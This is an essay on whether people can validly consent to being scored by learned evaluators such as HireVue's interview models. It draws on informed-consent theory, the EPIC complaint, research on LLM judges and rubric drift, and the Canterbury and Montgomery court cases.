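# Can People Consent to Being Judged by Criteria Nobody Wrote Down?

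## The question and the argument behind it

A learned evaluator is a computer model that scores or ranks people, or their work, using a rule it learned from examples. Employers use such models to screen job applicants, and schools use them to mark essays. Much of the debate about them is over whether the scores are accurate or fair. A narrower question is whether a person can validly consent to being judged by criteria that nobody wrote down.

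An applicant for a job in a hotel chain's call centre might receive an email with a link to a web page where she will record answers to five questions, with no interviewer present. Before the first question, she sees a notice that a model will score her answers, with a box to tick if she agrees. The Utah company HireVue, which sells such interviews to employers, shows applicants a consent statement before the scoring. According to HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025), applicants learn where and why the company uses AI, how it developed the model, how the model evaluates responses, and that the hiring team makes the final decision. An applicant who declines records the same interview, and a recruiter rates her answers by hand. Illinois has required employers to obtain such consent since January 2020, under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Video Interview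 Act*.

Suppose the applicant reads on the screen that the employer is looking for adaptability, along with a paragraph on how the company built the model. She still does not know what in her answers will raise or lower her score. The company may not know either, because of how it built the model.

### Learning to score from rated examples

A company first collects recorded answers from past interviews and pays trained raters to score them, usually with a rubric, a written guide to what makes an answer better or worse. HireVue trained around 60 raters and had two or three of them score each answer. It has gathered 99,411 expert ratings across its studies.

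Software then turns the transcript of each answer into a list of numbers, x₁ to xₙ, which record the words the applicant used and the context around them. In the simplest kind of model, the score is a weighted sum of those numbers:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The weights, w₁ to wₙ, begin as guesses. The training program compares the model's score for each answer with the raters' score and adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of the squared differences. If the raters gave an answer 4 and the model gave it 2.5, the difference is 1.5, which adds 2.25 to the sum. After many rounds, the engineers test the model on answers it has never processed. If its scores stay close to the raters' scores on those answers, the model is ready for use.

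The scoring rule consists of the finished weights and the step that turns words into numbers. Nobody at the company decided that mentioning a colleague should add a fifth of a point. The model learned from the scores the raters gave, not from the rubric that guided them. If the raters had slightly preferred long answers without noticing it, weights that favour length would have brought the model's scores closer to theirs, so training would have settled on those weights. Length would then have become a criterion, meaning a feature that changes the score, even though no designer chose it and the rubric doesn't mention it.

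Companies accept unwritten criteria because writing them down is so hard. HireVue recommends machine learning for tasks whose rules are "difficult to specify with precision", such as understanding language. If someone could describe a good answer in enough detail for a computer to follow, companies would have much less reason to use a system that learns from examples.

The examples don't have to come from raters. HireVue's chief technology officer, Loren Larsen, described a different method to the Washington Post reporter Drew Harwell for *A face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job* (2019). An employer's current workers took the assessment, and HireVue matched their responses with their job records, such as how well they had met sales quotas and how quickly they had resolved customers' calls. This method doesn't require a rubric, only that some workers did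 better than others.

### What consent requires

Consent changes what other people may do. A competent adult who gives it can permit acts that would otherwise violate her rights, but only if she understands what she is authorising, a condition that *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* sets out to explain. Most of the theory comes from medicine. The bioethicists Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in *Informed Consent*, went through the elements that writers in the field usually list. For the applicant in front of the screen, the main ones come to this:

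- **Disclosure:** someone tells her the material facts about the evaluation.
- **Understanding:** she grasps what they have told her.
- **Voluntariness:** nobody else controls her decision.
- **Competence:** she is able to take in the information and decide.
- **Authorisation:** she gives permission, which is more than going along with what someone proposes.

Much depends on what counts as "material". Material facts are those that would matter to a reasonable person, or to this particular person, in deciding whether to agree. Beauchamp and Faden warned that requiring full disclosure and complete understanding would make informed consent impossible to obtain, while requiring only a signature would strip the term of moral significance. Requiring disclosure of material facts is a middle course. Professional custom once determined what a doctor had to disclose, but American and English courts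 now rely on that test much less, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, partly because judges thought that patients should decide what is pertinent to them.

Beauchamp and Faden also distinguished two meanings of informed consent. One is approval that satisfies an institution's rules. The other is a person's own authorisation, given with substantial understanding and without control by others. Either can exist without the other. A minor may understand an operation well and approve it, but the hospital's rules will not count the approval. An adult may satisfy every rule by signing a form she has not understood. The case against consenting to learned evaluators is about the person's own authorisation, so an employer cannot answer it by producing a correctly completed form.

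### The argument

The case has three premises.

1. A person's consent to an evaluation is valid only if someone has told her the material facts about it.
2. The criteria of judgement are material facts.
3. With a learned evaluator, nobody can state the criteria accurately.

Therefore, a person's consent to evaluation by a learned evaluator is not valid.

The conclusion follows from the premises. If nobody can state the criteria, nobody can tell the applicant what they are. Since the criteria are material, she is missing a material fact, and her consent fails. A longer or more honest form would not help, because the employer has no accurate account of the criteria to give.

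The claim that criteria are material to consent draws much of its appeal from cases like that of Nicolette Vartuli, a University of Connecticut senior whom Harwell interviewed. Vartuli had researched HireVue before her assessment for a job at an investment bank. She answered confidently, used positive keywords and smiled a lot. She did not get the job, and she had no way to see how the system had rated her. She thought she might have spoken "a little too naturally". Knowing the criteria would have helped her prepare. It might also have affected whether she agreed to the assessment, and only this second effect would make the criteria material to her consent. An applicant can badly want to know the criteria in order to score better and still be willing to agree without knowing them.

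The argument could also fail on the word "criteria", which must mean the same thing in premises 2 and 3. If it means the broad quality the evaluator is supposed to measure, such as adaptability, premise 3 is false, because the employer can easily name that quality. If it means every feature of an answer that affects the score, and by how much, premise 3 looks strong. But it is then less obvious that all of this is material, because few reasonable people would want to read several hundred weights before deciding whether to sit an interview. To work, the argument needs a level of detail in between, fine enough that nobody can supply it but coarse enough that an applicant would care about it. Whether such a level exists is arguably the central question in the dispute.

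Voluntariness is a separate condition for consent, and the three premises don't address it. Suppose that researchers could print out a learned evaluator's criteria in plain English, and that an applicant read and fully understood them. If refusing still meant losing any chance at a job she badly needed, we could reasonably question how freely she had agreed. Her consent could therefore be defective even if the argument failed completely. An applicant with three other offers, by contrast, may choose with complete freedom and have no idea what she is agreeing to.

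### The complaint against HireVue

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, made a version of this argument on 6 November 2019, when it asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate HireVue for unfair and deceptive practices. The company's models at that time scored candidates' faces and voices as well as their words. EPIC argued in a single sentence of its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) that HireVue's algorithms were "secret—even to HireVue itself, in some cases", so it was impossible for candidates to know how their personal data was being used "or to consent to such uses".

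That is close to the three-premise argument but not identical to it. EPIC was writing about the use of personal data, much of it biometric, and only indirectly about standards of judgement. EPIC was also making a legal argument. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. EPIC cited the impossibility of consent to support its claim that candidates suffered an injury to their privacy. It argued separately that they could not avoid the harm because they had no opportunity to opt out.

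A company's criteria may be secret because it declines to publish them or because it doesn't know them. Harwell had reported that HireVue offered only a limited look at its algorithms, both to protect its trade secrets and because it "doesn't always know how the system decides". Only the second reason supports premise 3, because an order to publish would reveal criteria the company knows. EPIC asked the Commission for a similar order, which would make HireVue stop scoring candidates and publish the algorithms and criteria it used, according to The Washington Post's *Rights group files federal complaint against AI-hiring firm HireVue* (2019). That request is somewhat at odds with the allegation that, in some cases, HireVue itself did not know the criteria.

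The evidence for that allegation was also fairly thin. Harwell named no person or document as the source of the remark about the company's ignorance. When EPIC repeated the point in 2023, in comments to the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, it cited Harwell's article. The better reason to believe premise 3 is that training in general produces weights, not sentences.

The Commission declined to comment when EPIC filed its complaint. EPIC's page on the case, *In re HireVue*, lists no ruling, so the complaint seems not to have produced an official answer to the consent argument.

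HireVue announced in January 2021 that it would no longer use facial analysis, which it said "wasn't worth the concern". EPIC (2021) noted that the decision came a year after its complaint. HireVue gave the complaint less credit, saying that it had dropped the feature in March 2020 after internal research showed that facial analysis no longer added much to what the model could get from language (SHRM, *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*). The assessments kept using intonation for a while longer. The current models use only the words, and applicants can now opt out of AI scoring, which meets one of EPIC's objections. These changes don't affect the consent argument, because a model that learned from examples how to score transcripts has no more of a written rule than one that learned how to score faces.

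### Where the replies aim

Some critics of the argument challenge premise 1, the demand for all the material facts. They can point out that a patient may validly consent to a treatment whose side effects nobody has discovered yet. Similarly, an applicant might consent to a properly described procedure without knowing the exact standards it uses.

Larsen's defence of HireVue suggests a reply to premise 2. He told Harwell that the thinking of human recruiters was the "ultimate black box". If people can consent to an interview with a manager who could not say what she is looking for, perhaps the criteria are not material. If they can't, many ordinary interviews may have the same defect.

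Premise 3 is an empirical claim, and the people who build methods for explaining models dispute it. HireVue, for instance, deletes sentences from applicants' answers and measures how the score changes. One could also accept all three premises and the conclusion, and decide that employers should stop relying on consent and protect applicants in other ways, such as outside audits and a right of appeal.

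## What it means for an evaluation's criteria to be unwritten

Three things can be called an evaluation's criteria. The target is the quality an employer wants to measure, such as adaptability. The rubric is the written guide to better and worse answers. The scoring rule is the function the model uses to turn an applicant's words into a number. Employers can usually name the target and often produce a rubric, so the claim that nobody can state the criteria has to be about the scoring rule.

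An employer can write down a target without having a rubric, as with HireVue's method of training on workers' job records, which had a target such as high sales. Even with a written target, ordinary interviews can drift. Fuller, Sesser and Leeds (2026), in *Job Interviews Aren't Focusing on AI Skills. They Should*, analysed 23,000 interview transcripts and found that hiring processes often strayed from the skills employers had listed as priorities. Interviewers assessed technical abilities less rigorously than soft skills and often repeated topics.

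A rubric can exist without a written scoring rule. According to HireVue's guide for employers, if an applicant declines AI scoring, a recruiter rates her answers on the same written scales that guided the company's raters. The recruiter and the model could easily score the same answer differently, even though the rubric is identical.

A criterion is unwritten if it affects the score but no designer specified it and no document states it. The scoring rule is written down in one sense, since its weights are stored in a file, but nothing in that file names a feature that an applicant could recognise in her own answer.

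### Secret, vague, unwritten and unstatable

People often confuse unwritten criteria with secret, vague, or unstatable ones. Criteria are secret if someone knows them and withholds them, vague if someone has written them down in words that leave the verdict open, and unstatable if no short and accurate statement of them exists. An unwritten criterion may still be statable if someone works out what it is.

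HireVue keeps most of its rating scales secret. In *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, Liff, Mondragon and colleagues tested 15 of the company's earlier scoring models. They printed the scale for adaptability but described the full set as proprietary. Four of the five researchers worked at HireVue. An applicant who read every scale would know the whole rubric but still not the scoring rule, so disclosing secret criteria can leave other criteria unwritten.

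The scale for communication, which HireVue does publish, is a good example of vagueness. It has five levels, from novice to expert, but describes behaviour at only three of them. At the intermediate level a message is "reasonably organized", and at the expert level it is "well organized". Liff and colleagues report that psychologists drafted 216 such statements for the 15 competencies, revised them in focus groups and passed them to a technical writer, so the vagueness wasn't due to careless drafting. The team also collected real answers to illustrate all five levels. The raters therefore learned part of the standard from examples, much as the model did later.

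The social network X provides a case in which the code is public and the criteria are still unwritten. Its owner, Elon Musk, promised in January 2026 to release all the code that determines which posts the site recommends, as PPC Land, a trade publication, reported. The documentation that X (2026) released with the code includes the formula for ranking posts:

final score = Σ (weight × probability of an action)

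X ranks posts with a formula that weights the probability of each action a reader might take, including liking, replying, reposting, blocking and reporting. Blocking and reporting have negative weights. A model predicts each probability from what the reader has engaged with before. According to X, its engineers removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system. Someone whose post ranked low can learn from the formula that predicted replies count in a post's favour, but not why the model predicted so few replies to hers. X released a small trained version of the model with the code, but she would not find the reason written in words even in the full model's weights.

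It is much harder to find a criterion that is definitely unstatable, but medical imaging offers a candidate. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* reported that standard models could learn to predict patients' race from X-rays and other scans, although human experts knew of no obvious sign of race in such images. The models were using something, and radiologists could not say what it was. But *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found a more ordinary explanation in heart ultrasound videos, where predictions of race were less accurate, did not carry over well between institutions, and seemed to depend on known characteristics that differ between large groups of patients. This doesn't settle the matter for X-rays, which are a different kind of image, but it suggests that some criteria look unstatable only because nobody has identified them yet.

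Mathematics gives a more general reason why some criteria can't be stated. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that any explanation simpler than the model must contain some error, where simplicity means the length of the shortest program that does the job. However, the error could be tiny, and almost any applicant would be satisfied with a two-page explanation that gave the wrong score for one applicant in a million.

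Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved a stronger-looking result, which comes to this once we leave out some smaller terms:

log perplexity + length of explanation ≥ complexity of the output, given the input

Perplexity measures how badly a system predicts. An "explanation" here is one complete enough for a program to work out the system's behaviour to any precision. If the right outputs are complex and the system predicts them well, the explanation has to be long, and a person can't take in a very long one. Suzuki and Wang concluded that engineers should explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use.

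Their result has much more force for a chatbot than for an interview scorer, because the right-hand side of the inequality depends on how much information the output contains. A chatbot's output may run to pages, while a score from 1 to 5 takes only a few bits to specify. Applied to one answer at a time, the inequality therefore allows a very short explanation of an interview scorer, but it doesn't show that one exists. We would still have to investigate a given model to find out whether its criteria can't be stated or just haven't been written down.

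### How HireVue scores an answer

In the first of three stages, HireVue's system uses speech recognition software from Rev.ai to turn the recording into text. In English, the software gets fewer than one word in ten wrong on average.

Next, a language model turns the text into 768 numbers. HireVue started with RoBERTa, a model that Facebook designed, and trained it further on interview transcripts to make 19 versions, one for each competency HireVue measures. The numbers depend on context. In one of HireVue's examples, the word "green" gets different numbers in a sentence about a green initiative and a sentence about a green car. Nobody decided what any of the 768 numbers should stand for.

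Finally, a regression takes a weighted sum of the 768 numbers to produce a score for the competency. Matching the raters is only part of what the training program aims for. As Liff and colleagues describe the method, it minimises three things together:

prediction error + λ × (size of the weights) + β × (score gaps between demographic groups)

The λ term keeps the model from fitting quirks of its training examples. The β term reduces differences between groups, such as men and women, but somewhat lowers the model's agreement with the raters. Two psychologists compared the results for different values of β and chose one. That choice affected every applicant's score, and an employer could explain it in a sentence.

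HireVue has written a name, a definition and a five-level scale for each of the 19 competencies, and an employer can decide that teamwork should count for more than communication. The unwritten part is how the transcript becomes a score for each competency. HireVue's (2025) product summary also describes a separate tool, Interview Insights, that finds behaviours from the written scales in an applicant's answers and uses them to explain her ratings. Those explanations use the rubric's vocabulary, but the ratings still come from the regression.

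### What a correlation of 0.69 means

HireVue reports that its models' scores have an average correlation of 0.69 with the ratings of human experts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they had no linear relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two have in common:

0.69² ≈ 0.48

Roughly half of the variation in the models' scores is therefore shared with the human ratings.

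It would be a mistake to treat the other half as the work of hidden criteria. Some of it is noise in the ratings, because human raters disagree with one another and no model can predict random disagreement. Statisticians describe this with a reliability figure, which would be 1 if the ratings contained no noise. Suppose the raters' reliability were 0.8, a number chosen only for illustration. Dividing the correlation by the square root of the reliability estimates what it would have been with noiseless ratings:

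0.69 / √0.8 ≈ 0.77, and 0.77² ≈ 0.60

The shared part rises from about 48% to about 60%. Real raters may be noisier than that. In the study of the 15 earlier models, Liff and colleagues reported that the average reliability and the average correlation between model and raters were both 0.66. The same correction would raise that correlation to about 0.81 and the shared part to about 66%.

The correction generously assumes that the raters' errors are random. If most raters are swayed by a confident voice, their ratings will agree, and this shared bias will raise the reliability figure as if it were accuracy. HireVue also re-scored or removed answers on which its raters differed widely. This is sensible when training a model, but it may make the reported correlation higher than it would be on borderline answers.

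The remainder may have other sources too. The raters in the study by Liff and colleagues watched the videos, while the models had only the words, so a smile could affect a rating without affecting the model's score. Transcription errors add to the remainder, and the β penalty deliberately moves scores away from the ratings. An older HireVue help page mentions answers so full of technical language that the model cannot score them sensibly, though the company expected these to be rare. Some of the remainder may also come from habits of speech that raise the model's score but don't affect the ratings, and of all these sources, only those habits are unwritten criteria that the model uses and the raters don't.

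Unwritten criteria can also be present in the half that the model and the raters share. If a model has picked up its raters' taste for long answers, it will agree with them more closely. Even with a correlation of 1, the model and the raters could share any number of criteria that aren't in the rubric.

The way scores for different competencies move together is better evidence. Liff and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.58 between the models' scores on any two competencies. For communication the average was 0.74, higher than the correlation between the model's communication scores and the raters'. Some of this has ordinary explanations. People who adapt well may also solve problems well, and the raters judged communication on every answer, alongside the competency that answer was meant to test. But the researchers also thought a "common method effect" was likely, meaning that something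 about the interview format or the scoring pushed all the scores in the same direction.

*The Construct Validity of Automated Written Interview Competency Assessments* found a similar pattern with a language model as the scorer. 117 people wrote answers to questions about four competencies and to a neutral question about none of them. The competency scores correlated with each other and with the score for the neutral question. A general way of answering, perhaps fluency, probably earned credit on every question. If so, an employer who tells an applicant that the model is scoring her problem solving has left out something that affects her score.

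Even if the model agreed completely with the raters, it might not measure what the employer really wants to measure, which is usually job performance. Across five organisations, Liff and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between interview scores and measures such as supervisors' ratings and customer satisfaction. They cited 0.32 as the comparable average for structured interviews with human raters.

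### Language models that grade from a rubric

Many newer evaluators seem to avoid the problem. A developer gives a general-purpose language model the rubric and the answer and asks it for a score, instead of training a regression on thousands of ratings. Anyone can read the rubric that guides the model. *PReMISE* (2026) treats the model and the rubric together as the evaluator, because changing the rubric changes what the same model measures. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) goes further and holds that an evaluator "cannot apply a criterion absent from its rubric".

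If that were strictly true, these evaluators would have no unwritten criteria. It is probably true of qualities a designer wants but forgets to list, which the model can't be relied on to reward. But other unlisted factors can still affect the score. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites a series of studies in which the framing of the prompt or the order of the answers affected the verdict, and no reasonable rubric would award points for being listed first.

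Designers write the rubric's words, but the model learned in training how to apply them, and it applies some criteria more consistently than others. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) measured how reliably language models applied individual criteria. On one set of responses, reliability ranged from 0.66 to 0.89 for helpfulness and complexity, but only from 0.40 to 0.68 for coherence.

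A rubric can also leave out how to weigh its criteria against each other. Suppose one applicant scores 5 for clarity and 2 for teamwork, and another scores 3 and 5. With equal weights, the second applicant wins by 8 to 7. If clarity counts double, the first wins by 12 to 11. A rubric that lists both qualities without weights is consistent with either result, so a model that names a winner has supplied its own weights. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) points out that such a model's verdict can match a human grader's and still have no support in the rubric. Better reasoning doesn't help, because the rubric doesn't contain the answer. One remedy is to declare a winner only when one applicant is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, and otherwise to defer the decision.

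*Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes a real course in which an AI system examined students by chat. The system awarded the top grade in 20 of 40 exam attempts. A second model graded the same transcripts under the same rubric and grading rules and awarded the top grade in 2. After repeating the exercise with the original model, the researchers concluded that the gap came from the method of grading. The live system had built up its grade turn by turn during the conversation, while the later graders considered the whole transcript at once. The two researchers also graded ten of the attempts by hand, and one was clearly more lenient than the other. A student who had memorized the rubric could still have had no idea which of these standards she would face.

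Developers can narrow the gap. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) calls one form of the problem "rubric execution drift". It tests a system that fixes the interpretation of each criterion in advance and ties scores to passages in the text. The system's scores matched human scores more closely than the alternatives' did in most settings tested.

### Criteria that change during grading

There is some evidence that people can't write down all their criteria before they start grading, as an employer might be advised to do. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) asked nine people who build software with language models to devise automatic checks on a model's output. In the standard task, the model had to pick out well-known names from 100 tweets and describe each in a sentence. The participants chose criteria, marked outputs with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and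 talked through what they were doing.

As participants graded outputs, they changed their minds about what they wanted. Some redefined existing criteria and others added new ones, which Shankar and colleagues called criteria drift. One participant, who had graded some outputs before choosing any criteria, reported finding "some rules that aren't included in the prompt". Another thought the software should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

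Nine volunteers checking tweets are a small basis for conclusions about hiring, but later studies have seen much the same thing. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) followed a team that showed experts a chatbot's outputs alongside an AI judge's ratings so they could reconsider criteria they had already drafted. The experts found places where they disagreed with the judge. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents a scoring tool on the premise that criteria should come from examples the user has scored, because users can't list all their criteria at the start. HireVue seems to have expected drift too, since its raters met repeatedly to keep their standards aligned.

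*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people refined and added criteria after looking at outputs, but raised the question of whether they were discovering standards they had always held or just reacting to the peculiarities of those outputs. The difference matters for consent. A patient interviewer might get a rater to state an unwritten standard she already holds, but if the standard forms only when she sees a particular answer, nobody could have disclosed it to applicants beforehand.

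### Whether a function has criteria at all

A sceptic might say that talk of unwritten criteria is confused, because HireVue's regression is only arithmetic and contains no standard of judgement. On this view, people read criteria into the function afterwards.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives an idealised account of how people compare two answers, in which both the qualities that count and their weights depend on the pair. Politeness might decide one comparison and be irrelevant to the next. If models judge the same way, any general list of their criteria will be wrong about many individual cases.

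A criterion here is any feature that changes the score, and scoring functions have such features. An engineer could take 1,000 answers, add a sentence of padding to each and score them again. If the scores rose by a fifth of a point on average, length would be a criterion, even though no weight in the model is labeled "length". HireVue's own tests apply the same idea by removing phrases from answers.

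The sceptic is right that such a finding may be only roughly true. Padding might help short answers and hurt long ones, or help only when the applicant is describing a conflict. Each exception makes an accurate statement of the criterion longer, and with enough exceptions it becomes too long to state in practice. The same model could have some criteria that fit in a sentence and others that would fill a book.

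*Auto-Rubric* (2025) describes a method that extracts written criteria from people's preferences between answers and condenses them into a compact set, which a language model then applies. These criteria are easy to read and edit, but they don't fully answer the sceptic because they belong to a new evaluator. They don't describe the weights of a model trained on the same preferences in the usual way, and the new evaluator still has to interpret their wording.

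If the sceptical view were correct, it would damage the argument against consent. Premise 2 holds that the criteria are material facts, and an employer can't fail to disclose facts that don't exist. But the applicant could drop the word "criteria" and ask which changes to her answers would have changed her score. That question has an answer for any scoring function, even if nobody can state it briefly.

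## What consent permits and how much a person must know

A surgeon who cuts a patient open without her agreement commits a serious assault, because the patient has a claim against other people cutting her. Her consent releases the surgeon from that claim. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, call this side of consent a "permissive gateway". Where a person has no such claim, her consent isn't needed. *Machine Learning Applications in Healthcare and the Role of Informed Consent* gives the example of a doctor asking a patient how she is feeling, which doesn't require consent because the question breaks no moral or legal rule. Giving her a drug without her consent would break such a rule.

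The first two premises of the argument against learned evaluators are about what an applicant must know before she consents. They assume that the employer needs her consent for something, but it isn't obvious what that is.

### What the applicant gives up

One thing an applicant might waive by consenting is her claim to privacy, which gives her control over her data. An employer that secretly recorded her video call and sent the file to a software company would wrong her, whatever the company then did with it. To waive that claim, she needs to know who will hold the recording, for how long and for what purpose, but she doesn't seem to need to know the regression weights the company uses to score her.

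The purpose can be hard to define, though, because software can infer things from data that the person never meant to reveal. Pistilli and Trevelin recall that Target, an American retailer, used purchases such as vitamins, cotton balls and unscented products to predict which customers were pregnant. A father complained that Target was sending his teenage daughter advertisements for baby products, and later learned that she was pregnant. A customer who lets a shop record her purchases has hardly agreed to let it work out whether she is pregnant. If an interview model's score depended on signs of pregnancy or illness in an applicant's answers, an applicant who objected to that use of her data would also be objecting to a criterion.

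It is hard to show that applicants have a claim not to be judged by this method, which they could give up by consenting. A manager who reads a stack of CVs forms an opinion of each applicant without asking permission, and nobody thinks the applicants could have forbidden it. Applicants do have claims about how employers judge them, such as a claim not to suffer racial discrimination, but they can't waive most of those. An employer that persuaded an applicant to sign a form accepting racial discrimination would still be discriminating.

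If no one has a right not to be judged by a learned evaluator, an employer does not need consent to use one. The argument's conclusion that such consent is invalid could then be true without restricting the employer. Critics of learned evaluators would have to rely on other objections, such as inaccuracy or unfairness.

Legislators can create a claim that applicants wouldn't have on moral grounds alone, as Illinois did when it barred employers from using AI to evaluate applicants who had not consented. An employer can also create such a claim by asking for consent. If it notifies an applicant that she may decline and have a recruiter rate her answers instead, it has committed to not using the model without her agreement, and it may not mislead her about either option. In both cases she controls whether the employer uses the model on her answers. Her claim is narrower than a right to be judged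 by known standards, and philosophers of consent would disagree about whether she must know the standards to waive that claim.

### What she has to understand

Beauchamp and Faden, who defined informed consent as autonomous authorisation, set a fairly high standard for understanding. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), they said that a person fully understands an act when she grasps every relevant truth about its nature and foreseeable consequences. For consent, they required only a substantial part of that understanding, and they gave weight to what the person herself considers important. On their account, an applicant who fears that software will penalise her dialect might need to know the criteria, while one who talks like the raters might not.

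In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill treated consent as a waiver and objected to thinking of it mainly as the delivery of information to a patient. A patient sets aside certain norms, such as the rule against sticking needles into people, for a limited purpose and leaves the others in place. What she needs to know depends on which norms she sets aside. Before a blood test, she should know that a nurse will put a needle in her arm and what the laboratory will test for, but she doesn't need to know how the laboratory's machines work. By the same reasoning, an applicant should know that a model will score her, what material it will use and what decision the score will affect.

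Manson and O'Neill also pointed out that people consent to things under a description, and don't automatically consent to everything the description turns out to involve. A patient who agrees to a blood test has not agreed to an HIV test, even if that is the test the laboratory plans to run. Similarly, if a hiring model's communication score rises mainly with the length of the answer, an applicant who agreed to be scored on communication has not clearly agreed to be scored on length.

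Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich demand much less in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*. They argue that a person must understand only that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. The last condition requires her and the other party to share an understanding of how her consent will change what that party may do. An applicant can meet all three conditions without knowing any of the criteria. She knows that she can let the employer score her answers with a model by ticking the box, or refuse by leaving it empty.

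In a later article, Millum and Bromwich argued that what a researcher must disclose and what a participant must understand have different grounds. The usual view is that researchers have to disclose certain facts because participants have to understand them. On Millum and Bromwich's account, someone who doesn't realise that she is giving permission, or for what, hasn't given it. A researcher who hides an important fact also spoils the consent, but by taking improper control of the decision. So a researcher may sometimes enrol a willing participant who hasn't understood everything he was obliged to tell her.

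*Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* reports that some scholars think disclosing the details of a treatment is not enough if the patient doesn't understand them. Printing a model's weights on the consent form would likewise disclose details that the person signing wouldn't understand.

Still, the separation exposes a weakness in premise 1, which holds that consent is valid only if someone has told the person the material facts. If disclosure is meant to prevent improper control, the premise should cover only facts the employer knows or has avoided finding out. A company that knows its model rewards long answers but describes the score as a pure measure of communication is probably manipulating people, while a company that doesn't know this isn't manipulating anyone by failing to mention it.

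### What a given consent covers

The scope of a person's consent is the range of actions it permits. In *The Scope of Consent*, Dougherty (2021) argues that consent is behaviour that expresses a person's will about how someone else may act, and that certain evidence about how to interpret that behaviour determines the scope of the consent. A homeowner who tells a plumber to do whatever it takes to stop a leak has probably permitted him to lift a floorboard but not to demolish the kitchen, even if she never mentioned the kitchen and he thought she wouldn't mind.

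The main evidence of what an applicant has permitted is the notice on the screen. In Illinois, the notice would include the general types of characteristics the AI uses. If it mentions adaptability, she has presumably permitted the employer to reward signs of adaptability that nobody thought to list, such as a story about changing a plan halfway through. It would be a stretch to say she had permitted the employer to mark her down for using a regional expression.

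On this approach, a hidden criterion doesn't necessarily invalidate an applicant's consent. If a surgeon has valid consent to remove an appendix and also removes an ovary, the patient's consent doesn't cover removing the ovary, but it is still valid for the appendix. Likewise, an employer might have valid consent to score an applicant for adaptability but no consent for whatever else its model does.

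This suggests a better version of the original argument. The employer knows the limits of what the applicant agreed to, because it wrote the notice. If nobody can state the model's criteria, the employer can't be sure that the scoring stays within those limits. That is a serious problem, but testing could reduce it. For example, an employer can check whether regional phrases lower the score without having a complete list of criteria.

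### How courts decide what is material

Two court cases did much to replace the old rule of professional custom, which *How to effectively obtain informed consent in trauma patients* calls the "professional standard".

The American case, Canterbury v. Spence, concerned a 19-year-old with back pain. His surgeon recommended spinal surgery without mentioning a roughly 1% risk of paralysis. The day after the operation, the patient fell from his hospital bed, and he lost the use of his lower body. In 1972, a federal appeals court in Washington held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would likely consider it significant in deciding whether to go ahead.

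The UK Supreme Court decided Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board in 2015. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was expecting a large baby. Mothers like her have a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders will stick during birth. Her doctor didn't mention it, because the chance of grave harm to the baby was small and she believed that most women, if told, would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities. The court adopted much the same test as in Canterbury and added that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would care about it.

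Researchers work to a similar standard. According to *What do international ethics guidelines say*, they must tell participants about all the risks and discomforts that a reasonable person would consider material.

The doctor in Montgomery explained that she hadn't mentioned a risk because most patients would then have chosen differently. Her explanation is strong evidence that the risk was material, since a fact that would change most people's choice is clearly material. The same applies to an employer that doesn't disclose a criterion because applicants would then ask for a human rater.

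Premise 2, that the criteria are material facts, therefore looks true of some criteria and false of most. A model might lower the score for repeated words. If an applicant with a stammer can have a recruiter rate her answers instead, that criterion bears directly on her choice. Under the second part of the British test, an employer that knows about her stammer should realise this. A criterion that adds a hundredth of a point for mentioning a deadline would matter to almost nobody. The premise is also weaker if refusing means losing the job, because the applicant then has less of a choice for the criteria to inform.

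In American courts, a patient who sues under the Canterbury rule must also show that a prudent person would have declined the treatment if properly informed. Many applicants would struggle to meet an equivalent test. They would have wanted to know that the model favoured long answers, but they would still have applied and written long answers.

Both courts considered risks that doctors knew about or should have known about. Neither held that a patient's consent fails if the treatment later turns out to have had a danger nobody could have discovered. Premise 1, as it stands, is stricter than either judgment. But the employer does know that nobody has worked out exactly what the model rewards. It can tell the applicant this, and a reasonable person might well want to know it before ticking the box.

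### Agreeing to what nobody can describe

People often agree to things without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and how lithium steadies patients' moods is still unclear. The philosopher Alex John London cited both drugs in 2019 to argue that doctors can reasonably rely on opaque software if it has proved accurate. He wrote that "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque" decisions are commonplace in medicine, in a passage that Bjerring and Busch quote at length in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*. A patient who takes lithium needs to know how likely it is to help and what harm it may do, but few people would call her consent invalid just because scientists don't fully understand how the drug works.

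In the US, tissue donors can consent to research without knowing which studies will use their samples, as long as they are told what kind of information they will lack. Since 2018, federal research rules have allowed scientists to ask for broad consent, which covers future studies that nobody has designed yet. The scientists must tell the donor what types of research may take place. Unless they plan to inform her about each study, they must also tell her that they won't, and that she might have refused some of the studies if they had asked.

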